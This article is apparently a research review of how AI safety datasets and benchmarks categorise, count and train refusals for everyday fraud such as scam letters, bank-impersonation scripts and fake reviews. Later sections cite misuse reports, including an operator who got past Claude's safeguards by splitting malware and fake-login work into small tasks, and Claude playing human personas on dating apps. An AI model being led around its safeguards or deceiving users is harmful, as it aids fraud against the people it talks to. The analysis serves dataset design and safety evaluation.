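Some annotators may have looked beyond the listed categories. Their guidelines define danger as almost any kind of harm, including social, economic and emotional harm, which would cover many ordinary lies. But GPT-4's instructions and the annotation form both focus on the list, and an annotator in a hurry would probably follow it.

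### How a small swindle becomes minor

PKU-SafeRLHF also labels every unsafe pair with a severity level. Minor harm causes slight discomfort or limited social effects, breaks no law and needs no official response. Moderate harm may break the law and needs help from the government or professionals. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. Ji and colleagues report that 13.5% of unsafe pairs are minor, 72.5% are moderate and 14% are severe.

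These rules don't work well for fraud. Minor harm is supposed to break no law, but the example of a minor economic crime is leaving a restaurant without paying, which is generally illegal. Since the category consists of illegal acts, a strict reading would allow no minor economic crimes. An annotator who went by the example would probably call a $20 swindle minor, while one who went by the rule would call it moderate.

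Annotators also have to guess the scale of the harm. The same scam letter could go to one pensioner or a million people, and a single victim might lose $20 or their life savings. Scale is easier to judge for many of the other examples in the paper, such as a riot or a stolen state secret, because it is usually clear from the request.

When a pair involves several harms of very different severity, Ji and colleagues allow annotators to ignore the lesser ones, so a pair that includes fraud may not be labeled for it. In their example, a pair contains serious violence and physical harm but only minor psychological harm and economic crime, and annotators should record just the first two. This keeps the labels focused on the most important harms in the pair, but it also means that small frauds are the most likely to go unrecorded when the same answer contains something worse.

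The researchers trained a moderation model on these labels so that developers could respond differently to different levels of harm. For example, a developer might block severe content but only attach a warning to minor content, which would let small swindles through. The model was least reliable at the minor level. Only 52% of the pairs it labeled minor had the same label from annotators, and it identified 47% of the pairs that annotators had labeled minor.

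### Overlapping labels and the missing fraud count

Ji and colleagues argue that correlations like the 0.55 between Economic Crime and White-Collar Crime reflect real overlap between harms, which is a reasonable defence of the design. An accountant who embezzles money, for example, commits an economic crime by abusing a professional position. One example in the paper, about secretly bribing an official, has three labels: Privacy Violation, Economic Crime and White-Collar Crime. Forcing annotators to choose one would lose information. Ji and colleagues also found that finer categories were harder to keep separate.

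The categories are too broad to separate fraud from other crimes. Economic Crime includes both consumer fraud and tax evasion, and Cybercrime includes both scams and computer viruses. Overlap between categories doesn't prevent a count, because the released file records whether each category applies to each answer. Software can therefore find every answer labelled as economic or white-collar crime and count it once. Adding a narrower "fraud" label to the existing ones would make it possible to count fraud while keeping the benefits of overlap.

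Overlap between categories makes the labels harder to reproduce. The moderation model predicted the exact set of categories 71.3% of the time. This measure is strict, since finding two of the three labels on the bribery example would count as a failure. If the test included safe pairs, which have no categories to mix up, accuracy on unsafe pairs alone could be lower. Ji and colleagues attribute the errors to annotator bias and overlap between categories, and acknowledge that annotators labelled some pairs inconsistently.

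The released data includes two similar answers with different labels. They respond to a question about the best time to steal from people's homes, and they give similar advice about going at night or when nobody is around. Annotators labelled one as violence but not economic crime, and the other as economic crime but not violence. Answers about subtler offences such as fraud could also be labelled inconsistently.

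Both teams say they plan to improve their categories, and Ji and colleagues add that financial uses of AI need more specialised annotation. BeaverTails-V, a later dataset of images and questions, already uses different categories. *SGM* (2025) lists nine main ones, including "Unethical Betrayal and Deceptive Behavior", but none specifically for financial crime.

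## Do other datasets define fraud more clearly?

Other datasets define fraud only slightly more clearly. Several safety datasets have a label that includes the word "fraud", unlike BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, but few define what the label covers. Neither pretexting nor fake reviews appears in any of these labels.

### Training sets

WildGuardMix contains 92,000 labelled examples for training and testing models that check conversations for harm. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) divides harm into 13 subcategories, including "Fraud & Assisting Illegal Activities". The second half of that label could cover almost any crime. In the released data, prompts with this label include requests for ways to make an illegal drug and to carry drugs across a border.

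To generate prompts with GPT-4, the researchers listed narrow topics by hand within each subcategory, then gave GPT-4 a topic and a description of the subcategory and asked for three requests that a model should refuse. Each request kept that subcategory as its label, whatever GPT-4 had written. For example, a request for a fake job offer to lure applicants into a scam is labelled as sexual content. Human annotators checked the test examples, but they judged only whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the model had refused, so they wouldn't have corrected a wrong subcategory.

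*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced a companion training set, WildJailbreak, with 262,000 examples by Ai2's count. The set also has 13 risk categories and lists "assisting illegal activities" among the malicious uses, so it is no better for picking out scams.

Aegis 2.0, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, has two categories that could cover fraud. It sorts 34,248 samples into 12 core categories and nine finer ones (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, *Aegis2.0*, 2025). The definition of the core category "Criminal Planning/Confessions" includes helping people plan financial crimes, but the finer category "Fraud/Deception" has no definition.

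Annotators chose "Other" when no core category applied, then picked from a list of further harms or described the problem in their own words. The researchers later grouped these answers into the nine finer categories, which they describe as sparse. An annotator who followed the instructions would put the lottery letter under criminal planning, so it would not be labeled "Fraud/Deception". A search for that label alone could miss the clearest frauds in the dataset.

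One of the paper's experiments does mention scams by name. To test whether their model could apply rules it hadn't trained on, Ghosh and colleagues wrote a category called "Financial Advice". It forbids phishing and other scams to obtain sensitive financial information, a description close to the legal meaning of pretexting. But they added this category only after training, so it doesn't label any of the training data.

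NVIDIA hasn't added the missing definition in its later models. It trained *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* on a newer dataset but kept the same list of categories, which includes "Fraud/Deception" without defining it. *nemotron 3 content safety* (2026) still lists the Aegis 2.0 data among its references.

RefuseWeb is for an earlier stage of training, when a model is learning to predict text. To build it, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) took web texts that their classifiers had rated 4 or 5 for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. They had a model turn each text into a dialogue in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. They list economic harm, fraud and deception separately as example harms, but define none of them. The rating threshold probably matters more than the list, because a page of invented restaurant reviews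 looks harmless and would be unlikely to score the 4 needed for inclusion.

### Evaluation sets

*SORRY-Bench* has the clearest category for scams. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote or adapted ten requests for each of its 44 classes. The description of Class 14, "Fraud, Scams, and Deception", uses a phishing email as its example, and the paper's sample request for the class is for a lottery letter asking for a fee. Insider trading, money laundering and tax fraud have their own class, "Financial Crimes", so they aren't mixed with scams as they are under PKU-SafeRLHF's "Economic Crime".

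Fake reviews are harder to place. Despite its name, the class "False Advertising" is described as covering only advertisements for harmful or unhealthy products, such as tobacco and payday loans. Xie and colleagues give one sample request for each of the 44 classes, and none is for a fake review.

The way Xie and colleagues built their scheme may help explain this. They combined the categories of ten earlier datasets and split up the broad ones. GPT-4 then sorted the old requests into the new classes, and four of the researchers read everything it had placed under "Others" to see whether another class was needed. This method can reveal a missing class only if an earlier dataset contains requests that belong in it. The researchers also list the main categories of earlier benchmarks. Six of these benchmarks have a category with "fraud" or "scams" in its name, but none has one that mentions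 pretexting or reviews.

*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) avoids this dependence on older datasets. Its 45 mid-level categories, and the 314 specific risks within them, come from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version with 21 more risks, reports "Fraud" and "High-Risk Financial Activities" separately.

A scheme based on official rules can still miss ordinary dishonesty. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) praises AIR-Bench for documenting its coverage, but notes that it doesn't specify what risks might arise outside institutional frameworks. Everyday lies, such as praising a friend's meal without having eaten it, could be among those risks. The paper also points out that AIR-Bench tests only single exchanges, which is a poor fit for pretexts that build up over several messages.

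*JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories. One category is "Fraud/Deception", which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines circularly as "Fraudulent or deceptive activity". *SALAD-Bench* (2024) has 66 categories at its most detailed level. It places "fraud or deceptive action" under malicious use and "debatable trade affairs" under socioeconomic harms.

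### Three requests in eight schemes

The table shows where the lottery letter, the script for posing as bank staff and the invented customer reviews would go in eight schemes. "Stated" means a published definition or example covers the request. "Reading" means the placement is an interpretation, usually because the scheme gives only a category's name or because several categories fit.

| Scheme | Lottery letter | Bank script | Invented reviews |
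|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tags | Fraud & deception (reading) | Fraud & deception, or soliciting personally identifiable information (reading) | Fraud & deception, or non-violent unethical behavior (reading) |
| BeaverTails | Financial Crime, Property Crime, Theft (stated) | Financial Crime, Property Crime, Theft, or Privacy Violation (reading) | Non-Violent Unethical Behavior (reading) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Economic Crime (stated) | Economic Crime or Mental Manipulation (reading) | Economic Crime, Mental Manipulation or no category (reading) |
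| WildGuardMix | Fraud & Assisting Illegal Activities (reading) | Fraud & Assisting Illegal Activities, or Private Information (Individual) (reading) | Fraud & Assisting Illegal Activities, or False or Misleading Information (reading) |
| Aegis 2.0 | Criminal Planning/Confessions (stated) | Criminal Planning/Confessions or PII/Privacy (reading) | Fraud/Deception or Immoral/Unethical (reading) |
| SORRY-Bench | Fraud, Scams, and Deception (stated) | Fraud, Scams, and Deception (reading) | Fraud, Scams, and Deception (reading) |
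| *JailbreakBench* | Fraud/Deception (stated) | Fraud/Deception (stated) | Fraud/Deception (stated) |
| *SALAD-Bench* | Fraud or deceptive action (reading) | Fraud or deceptive action (reading) | Fraud or deceptive action, or debatable trade affairs (reading) |

Five of the eight schemes have a category that explicitly covers the lottery letter. Only *JailbreakBench* has one that explicitly covers the other two requests, and its definition is wide enough to include every kind of deception. This makes requests easy to classify, but the label doesn't show which kind of fraud they involve.

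The bank script often falls between the fraud and privacy categories. The reviews are the hardest of the three to classify. Depending on the classification scheme, they could count as fraud, unethical behaviour, misinformation or a questionable business practice, and in PKU-SafeRLHF they might fit no category.

### What goes wrong when datasets are combined

Developers who combine datasets have to translate several sets of labels into one. *ReasoningShield* (2025), a study of how to detect unsafe content in models' written reasoning, combines labels from *AIR-Bench 2024* and *SALAD-Bench*. Its class "Deception & Misinformation" includes manipulation, fake news and social media rumours as well as fraud, so the size of the class can't be used as a count of fraud. Privacy categories go into a different class, "Rights Violation". The bank script would therefore go into "Deception & Misinformation"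 if its original label was fraud and into "Rights Violation" if it was privacy.

Combined datasets can also keep overlapping labels. Bud Ecosystem's *We Just Released the World’s Largest Open Dataset for AI Guardrails* announces a collection of about 4.5 million samples in 26 categories. A scam could fit either "financial_crime_property_crime_theft", which repeats the wording of a BeaverTails label, or "fraud_deception_misinformation". If the first category contains examples from BeaverTails, a developer who searched only the second would miss the scams among them.

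The choice of mapping can change a count enormously. Suppose a developer combines BeaverTails with the training part of WildGuardMix and wants to know how much fraud the result contains:

- If only labels containing the word "fraud" count, the total is 2,280 examples, all from WildGuardMix.
- If BeaverTails' category for financial crime, property crime and theft also counts, the total rises to 34,439.
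- If both datasets' categories for unethical behaviour count too, it reaches about 103,600, including some double counting where a pair has two labels.

None of these totals is a good estimate of everyday fraud. The first leaves out every scam in BeaverTails and includes drug smuggling from WildGuardMix, while the last includes pranks and swearing.

The same request can also appear more than once. BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix all contain prompts from Anthropic's datasets. Rao and colleagues took 9,491 from them, including some that were already in the first version of Aegis. A crowdworker's prompt about a lottery scam could enter a combined dataset three times, labelled as financial crime in BeaverTails, as criminal planning in Aegis 2.0 and with no fraud label in WildGuardMix. A developer can remove exact copies, but still has to decide which label to keep. Slightly altered copies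 are harder to find, and the BeaverTails team added context to some of its questions.

Disagreement over what "unsafe" means can do more damage than disagreement over categories. A scam request followed by a firm refusal counts as safe in BeaverTails, but could count as unsafe in Aegis 2.0 because of the request. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models judge the answers in unsafe conversations separately. When they instead trained a model with the conversation labels applied to the answers, it did no better than chance at judging whether answers were harmful. A developer who merged the two datasets without checking what each label referred to could also mistake conversation labels for answer labels.

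One solution is to ignore the old labels and reclassify every request under a single scheme. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to do this for 3,656 requests from ten earlier datasets. This makes the datasets comparable, but the results depend on one model's judgement. GPT-4 could give each request only one class, so it had to choose between fraud and privacy for anything like the bank script. Xie and colleagues also instructed it to choose "Others" whenever a request was neutral or unclear, so it might well have put a plainly worded request for a dozen short restaurant reviews in that class.

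### Should fraud have one label or several?

The main argument for broad labels is that they are easier to apply. An annotator who sees the bank script can choose "fraud" without deciding whether it is mainly a scam, an impersonation or an attempt to get private data. A longer list can be hard to manage, as Aegis 2.0 shows. The team asked annotators to use as few categories as possible and held regular training sessions and audits, but agreement still reached only about 74%. That figure covers all topics, so it doesn't show how often annotators disagreed about fraud.

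Narrow labels also need more data. SORRY-Bench has ten requests for all fraud, scams and deception. Splitting them among scams, pretexting and fake reviews would leave three or four of each, too few for a reliable score. A developer who only wants a model to refuse all three may not need to distinguish them.

But a broad label can hide missing types of fraud. If a dataset has 2,000 examples under "fraud", nobody can tell from the total whether 1,900 of them are phishing emails. If fake reviews had their own label, it would be easy to see when the dataset contained none. *AIR-Bench 2024* found gaps on a larger scale by comparing earlier benchmarks with its own detailed list. Even the broadest of them, *SALAD-Bench*, covered only 71% of the list's mid-level categories.

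Narrow labels also let developers make different choices about what to allow. Xie and colleagues give the example of legal advice, which some developers might allow and others might consider too risky. Similarly, a company that makes web-design software might want its model to write placeholder reviews but never a lottery letter, which is hard to train for if both have the same label. Ghosh and colleagues add that products often need to give users a reason for blocking a request. The label "Fraud & Assisting Illegal Activities" would be a poor explanation for a web designer who had asked for sample reviews.

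Separate categories can also reveal differences in how models behave. *AIR-BENCH Live* scores each answer from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.79 on high-risk financial activities but only 0.25 on fraud. A single category for financial harm would have given the model a middling score and hidden how often it helped with fraud.

There is less evidence that narrow labels improve training. Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of a safety model on the same samples with the same safe and unsafe labels. One version used only the core categories, and the other also used the nine finer ones, including "Fraud/Deception". They compared the versions by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The longer list raised the average score from 0.787 to 0.803. When the researchers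 added examples of refusals to the training data, the shorter list scored higher, at 0.813 against 0.808. These differences are small, and the experiment didn't measure performance on fraud separately.

Longer definitions didn't consistently help the model either. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the short list of core categories with full descriptions of what each one allowed and prohibited, the average score rose slightly without the refusal examples and barely changed with them. They suspect the model they started from had already learned what the category names meant. If so, a clear definition of fraud probably helps people label and count examples more than it helps train the model.

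A dataset can have many categories and still not distinguish between kinds of fraud. SORRY-Bench has 44 classes, including one for promoting religion and another for crimes involving animals, but scams, pretexting and fake reviews probably all share a single class. A better compromise would be to keep one broad fraud label and ask annotators who choose it to add a second, narrower one. Synthetic datasets could do this with little extra work. Rao and colleagues already gave GPT-4 a narrow topic for each group of requests, and keeping that topic as a second label would make the different kinds of fraud much easier to count.

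## How much everyday fraud do the datasets contain, and how realistic is it?

Fraud is one of the more common topics in public safety datasets, at least in those built for testing. But the published figures don't show which kinds of fraud the requests cover, and many requests are shorter and more openly dishonest than the ones scammers send to chatbots.

### Fraud is not a rare topic

SORRY-Bench provides the strongest evidence that fraud is not thinly covered. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 sort 3,656 requests from ten earlier datasets into 44 classes. Fraud was among the most over-represented classes, with about three times as many requests as self-harm. System intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes were also over-represented, while few requests involved animal-related crimes or violations of personal privacy.

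GPT-4 classified the requests without worked examples, and the researchers' review of those it put under "Others" wouldn't catch a theft misclassified as fraud. But such mistakes would have to be very common to create a threefold gap, so the people who built these ten datasets clearly did consider fraud.

The result is weaker evidence about training data, because the ten datasets were mainly evaluation sets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, two popular collections of harmful requests for testing models. They didn't include Anthropic's red-team data, BeaverTails or PKU-SafeRLHF. The category that includes fraud is the third largest in BeaverTails, which is consistent with the result, but that category also includes theft and hacking.

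In Xie and colleagues' overview of earlier benchmarks, four of the ten datasets list fraud or scams as a main category, and only one, SimpleSafetyTests, lists self-harm. Part of this gap probably exists because several teams never set out to cover self-harm, so the comparison is weak evidence that the datasets cover fraud well.

Even an over-represented class can be small, because 3,656 requests spread evenly over 44 classes would give each only about 83. After Xie and colleagues removed poor requests and duplicates to build their own benchmark, many classes had fewer than ten good requests left. They describe this filtering as a separate step after sorting the requests into classes, so the threefold figure may include duplicates.

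### What a full category can hide

The count also puts all "Fraud, Scams, and Deception" into one class. Xie and colleagues give no separate figures for scams, pretexting and fake reviews, and neither do the papers on Anthropic's red-team data, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. The nearest published numbers are for broader categories that mix fraud with other offences. Splitting those totals reliably would require reading and relabelling the requests.

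Datasets with plenty of fraud could still contain little pretexting. GPT-4 might have classified a script for tricking someone out of their account details as a violation of personal privacy, which is one of the under-represented classes. If it classified most pretexting requests that way, the datasets can't contain many of them. If it classified most of them as fraud, they could make up a large or small part of that class.

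Nine graduate students and scholars collected the requests in SORRY-Bench, and each took charge of about five classes, so one person seems to have chosen or written all ten fraud requests. The guidelines asked for varied themes and lengths, which helps, but ten requests from one person are unlikely to cover everything from romance scams to invented restaurant reviews.

Most of the requests in SORRY-Bench are new. Of the 440, 26 exactly match one from the earlier datasets, and 75 share more than 80% of their words with one, by the researchers' measure of overlap. A model that had memorised refusals to the older fraud requests would still be tested on many unfamiliar ones.

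A longer list of risks can prevent some gaps in coverage. *AIR-Bench 2024* has 5,694 prompts for its 314 specific risks, an average of about 18 each. A kind of fraud with its own entry is therefore likely to have several prompts, but one without an entry may have none. The list can also expand into areas other than everyday fraud. The 21 risks that *AIR-BENCH Live* added in 2026 are mostly about synthetic media and security, such as the theft of model weights.

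The updated benchmark also tests models with only eight prompts per risk, an original and an altered version in each of four languages, for a total of 2,680. This is reasonable for comparing models across hundreds of risks, but less useful for finding out whether a model that refuses one phishing email would refuse a different one.

Some dataset builders have used templates to add prompts to categories that had few. *ALERT* (2024), a benchmark based on Anthropic's red-team data, filtered the transcripts and then generated extra prompts for categories that had too few left. Its templates are sentences with blanks that software fills from lists. One asks for help cheating on taxes in a named state. Changing the state could produce 50 prompts from a single idea, but a model that refused one would probably refuse the rest.

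The choice of templates is also a clue about the original data. Tax cheating apparently belonged to a category with too few usable examples among the 38,961 transcripts, which is some evidence that at least one kind of financial dishonesty was rare there. Another template is a request for a fake article or blog post to improve someone's reputation. This is close to a request for fake reviews, but for one longer piece rather than a dozen short ones from invented customers.

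*GuardPhish* (2026) shows how varied a single type of fraud can be. Its researchers identified about 42 phishing scenarios across websites, emails, text messages and phone calls. They drew on incident reports, earlier datasets and sources such as the FBI's annual crime reports and lists of brands that phishing sites impersonate. A general benchmark with ten fraud requests could cover only a fraction of these scenarios, even if all ten were about phishing.

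### How the mix compares with reported fraud

Without counts of each type of fraud, nobody can say exactly how far the mix in these datasets differs from real life, but official figures show what a realistic mix would need to include.

Impersonation would be prominent in a dataset that reflected the fraud people report. In 2025, imposter scams were the kind of fraud most often reported to the FTC for the ninth year in a row (FTC, 2026). Scams that impersonate businesses cost victims nearly $1 billion, with the highest losses in those involving fake banks. Some of the costliest impersonation scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. A script for posing as bank staff would therefore help with a common and costly kind of fraud, yet it is hard to place in many classification schemes.

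Pretexting is also part of other frauds. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), which classified scams by the psychological techniques behind them, found that scammers tried to appear credible in nearly every scenario, usually by impersonating someone. For example, scammers pose as recruiters to make fake job offers and as charities to ask for donations. A model trained on a dataset with many such scams would learn something about pretexting even if none of them were labeled as pretexting.

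The ranking changes when scams are ranked by money lost. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion of reported losses in 2025, about half the total and more than twice the figure for imposter scams. The average victim lost over $10,000. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF both mention investment fraud in their guidance, as pyramid schemes or false investments, but a mention doesn't show how many examples of it the datasets contain.

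Phishing, by contrast, draws many complaints but relatively small losses. Strozniak (2026), in *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*, reports that phishing and spoofing drew 191,561 complaints to the FBI, more than any other internet crime, with losses of $215 million, or roughly $1,100 per complaint. SORRY-Bench uses a phishing email as the example for its fraud class, which is a good choice by number of complaints but not by money lost.

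Fraud also changes faster than datasets do. The FTC recorded a 40% rise in reports of government imposters in 2025, partly because of text messages demanding payment for unpaid road tolls. Anthropic's crowdworkers finished their attacks in June 2022 and may never have seen such a message. A model might still recognise the scam, since a fake toll notice works much like any other fake bill, but the data provides no direct training on toll scams.

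None of these figures measures how often people ask a language model for help with fraud. A scammer might need only one letter to reach a million people, while a romance scam with a single victim could take hundreds of messages. Losses can also rise without more attempts. In 2024, the FTC received about as many fraud reports as the year before, but reported losses rose 25%, as the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money grew from 27% to 38%. A dataset matched to losses would contain many investment scams, whether or not scammers often use models to write them.

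Complaint figures also miss most fraud. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. It estimates that consumers could have lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, while reported losses were just over $12 billion. Under-reporting is probably worst for fake reviews, because a diner who has a bad meal after reading a fake review is unlikely to know the review was fake. A low number of complaints is therefore a poor reason to leave fake reviews out of a dataset.

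### What scammers ask chatbots for

Reports by AI companies on the misuse of their own models are a better guide to what scammers type, and they suggest that much of it looks like office work. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT for fairly simple tasks such as translation. One scam centre also used it to draft internal announcements, organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places.

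Some requests were more elaborate and had little in common with a one-line question about how to run a scam. One group had ChatGPT write biographies for invented investment experts and social media posts in their voices. The scammers often pasted in messages that seemed to come from victims and asked the model to reply as the fake expert. Another group had an entire staged group chat translated from Chinese in a single request, with an "expert" and several supposed investors of varying confidence.

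Pretexting is prominent in these cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation that targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as law firms and US officials who could recover the money, then charged upfront fees. They had ChatGPT make a fake bar association membership card, an obvious warning sign. But they most often asked it to translate messages to and from victims, sometimes in American English or in the style of a lawyer, and immigrants with a legal problem might ask for the same thing.

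Scammers also mix different types of fraud. The network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time, and often combined them. Some of its members built trust through a fake dating profile before suggesting an investment. A dataset with separate examples of romance and investment fraud could still lack a conversation that begins as one and ends as the other.

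Anthropic's August 2025 report covers a similarly varied set of cases, grouping a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service that supplied synthetic identities together as fraud (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes deceptive employment schemes and a "task scam", in which victims pay to unlock earnings that don't exist. None of these cases is mainly about fake reviews.

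That absence is weak evidence that people rarely ask for fake reviews. Companies investigate organised operations, and they are unlikely to investigate a café owner who asks for five glowing reviews. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. Both companies can also report only what they detect. The reports are good evidence that certain kinds of request occur, but they can't show what share of fraud requests each kind makes up.

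### How realistic are the requests?

Like BeaverTails, *SafetyFlow* (2025) contains very short requests. It used AI agents to assemble a benchmark of 23,446 prompts, and those in its information safety section average about 18 words. The researchers consider brevity a strength because short prompts still expose weaknesses in models. But 18 words are too few to include a victim's last three messages, a fake adviser's life story and an instruction to keep the conversation going.

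Longer requests aren't always more realistic. SORRY-Bench's sample fraud request, for the lottery letter, is more than 60 words long, partly because it says that the letter should target vulnerable people and that the payment should be untraceable. A scammer has no reason to tell the model either of these things, since a letter that asks for a "processing fee" works just as well without the explanation.

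The requests are openly harmful because Xie and colleagues told their collectors to make the harmful purpose clear and to leave out most requests that a model could answer safely. They had a good reason. A helpful answer to an ambiguous request may be acceptable, so including such requests makes a refusal rate hard to interpret. But the benchmark therefore excludes requests like the one for a dozen short restaurant reviews, where it is hard to tell whether anything is wrong.

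The same problems affect the older sets. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely too heavily on wording that makes bad intent obvious and contain many near-identical requests. Both researchers work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that could benefit if developers distrusted existing datasets. But Xie and colleagues, who have no such obvious interest, also found a lack of variety in AdvBench, where every harmful request is phrased as a command.

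Near-duplicates affect the count of fraud requests as well as their realism. The threefold figure comes from ten datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. If the fraud requests in those two repeat one another as much as their other requests do, the fraud class contains fewer distinct ideas than its size suggests. The published ratio doesn't show how much of the gap would remain after removing the repeats.

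Xie and colleagues made 20 altered versions of every SORRY-Bench request, using slang, misspellings, appeals to authority, Morse code and languages such as Tamil. This gave the ten fraud requests 200 variants, but no new scams, so it didn't broaden the dataset's coverage of fraud. The variants do test whether a model refuses the same scam in different words, which is useful because many scammers use translated messages.

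Real scammers are sometimes as blunt as the prompts in the datasets. In one romance scam that OpenAI disrupted, some users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". In earlier OpenAI cases, other users asked about the criminal penalties for online fraud. Openly dishonest requests are also the easiest for a model to recognise, so a model that fulfils them has a serious problem. They are a sensible minimum test, but a model that passes could still help a slightly more careful scammer.

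In another case from Anthropic's 2026 report, an Iranian operator was building malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into small web-development tasks. The operation was surveillance rather than everyday fraud, but someone building a fake bank website could divide the work the same way.

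Sometimes even a whole conversation doesn't reveal the fraud. Anthropic describes a company that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". An annotator who saw only one of these conversations would probably have marked it safe.

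A realistic dataset would also need many harmless requests that contain scam text. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to carry them out. Someone asking whether a suspicious lottery letter is genuine sends the model nearly the same words as a scammer who wants the letter polished. Xie and colleagues designed SORRY-Bench to leave out harmless and neutral requests, and they recommend testing for over-refusal separately.

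Adding realistic fraud is therefore harder than adding more fraud. If a dataset labelled every request to translate a message from an investment adviser as harmful, a model trained on it would fail to help many honest customers. The label makes sense only with other evidence, such as earlier messages showing that the adviser was invented. PKU-SafeRLHF provides a little context by adding a sentence of background to its generated questions. A longer record of the conversation would give annotators more evidence, but it would take longer to read and could expose details about real victims.

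## What do the datasets teach as the right answer?

In much of the public preference data, the preferred answers don't decline scam requests, so even a dataset with many of these requests can train a model badly.

### Why a preference pair sets no minimum standard

Reward models usually learn from preference pairs through a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. It turns the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the probability that an annotator will prefer the first:

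P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A scores 0.5 and answer B scores −0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 73% of the time. If they did choose A, training increases the difference. A difference of 3 would raise the probability to about 0.95.

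Adding 10 to both scores makes them 10.5 and 9.5, but the difference is still 1 and the probability is still 0.73. No particular score means "acceptable", so the formula applies equally to two careful refusals and two working scam letters.

PKU-SafeRLHF has a real pair of this kind, about breaking into a government database. Both answers recommend phishing emails that seem to come from a trusted source, and one also suggests pretexting. Annotators marked both answers as unsafe and severe, but Ji and colleagues show that the annotators ranked the one with pretexting as less harmful, perhaps because the other gives more detail about what the intruder does next. A reward model trained only on that ranking would learn to give a higher score to the answer that recommends both phishing and pretexting.

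Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train on pairs without a reward model, applies the same formula to the language model's own probabilities. It rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected answer falls further. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, saw chosen answers become less likely in this way when they trained Google's Gemma 2. Training on a pair of scam letters might therefore make the model less likely to write either letter, but it wouldn't determine what the model writes instead.

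The risk is more direct when developers first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their training experiment, because this step trains the model to imitate the chosen scam letter.

### How good are the chosen answers?

The best evidence on the HH harmlessness pairs comes from the 2024 audit. Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations to work out what kinds of answer workers had preferred, then drew a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 chosen answers and sorted them by hand:

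| Rating | Share of chosen answers | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Misunderstands, repeats the question, asks for more information or produces nonsense |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful views about a group |

If the sample is representative, about 18,000 chosen answers in the full set are harmful. According to the audit, workers preferred these answers because the other reply was worse, so the workers weren't necessarily careless.

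An unhelpful answer, such as replying "I don't understand" to a request for a lottery letter, does no harm, but it doesn't identify the scam either. Training on many such answers could teach a model to act confused by any request that resembles those in the data, including a bank's request for a genuine customer letter.

These ratings are somewhat uncertain because they come from a single round. When the auditors rated 400 of the answers again, the totals were similar, with 162 rated harmful in one round and 170 in the other, but agreement on individual answers was moderate (kappa 0.50). The share rated acceptable may also be slightly low, because some workers asked harmless questions, such as what the assistant would write in alphabet soup. An ordinary answer to one of those doesn't clearly fit any of the three ratings.

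The audit reports ratings only for all topics combined, so the share of harmful answers to fraud requests could be well above or below 43.7%. Scam letters are easy to write, so fraud requests might get fewer confused answers and more harmful ones.

A few of the published examples involve dishonesty. In one, a user asks how to pay an illegal immigrant off the books, and the chosen answer offers to help before suggesting something much worse. In another, a user claiming to be a detective asks for help framing an innocent homeless man for murder. The rejected reply suggests also accusing him of an earlier killing, while the chosen reply asks whether the user could pick a different homeless person. These examples show that workers sometimes chose answers that went along with a deception, but they don't show how often this happened.

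A developer could estimate the figure for fraud by searching the pairs for scams and rating the chosen answers. The auditors trained a classifier to extend their ratings to the whole dataset, but it was only 52% accurate on acceptable answers, the group that matters most here. Reading a few hundred fraud pairs would be more reliable than using the classifier.

### What a safe or unsafe label adds

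The safe and unsafe labels in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF address part of this problem by supplying the fixed point that the preference formula lacks. Ji and colleagues use them to train a "cost model" to give the more harmful answer in each pair a higher score, and to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

If two scam letters have costs of 2 and 1, subtracting 3 from both gives −1 and −2, which leaves the ranking unchanged but puts both letters on the safe side of zero. The formula for the second part of the training then raises the penalty for the two letters from about 0.44 to 3.44. The cost model can therefore learn both that one letter is worse and that neither is acceptable.

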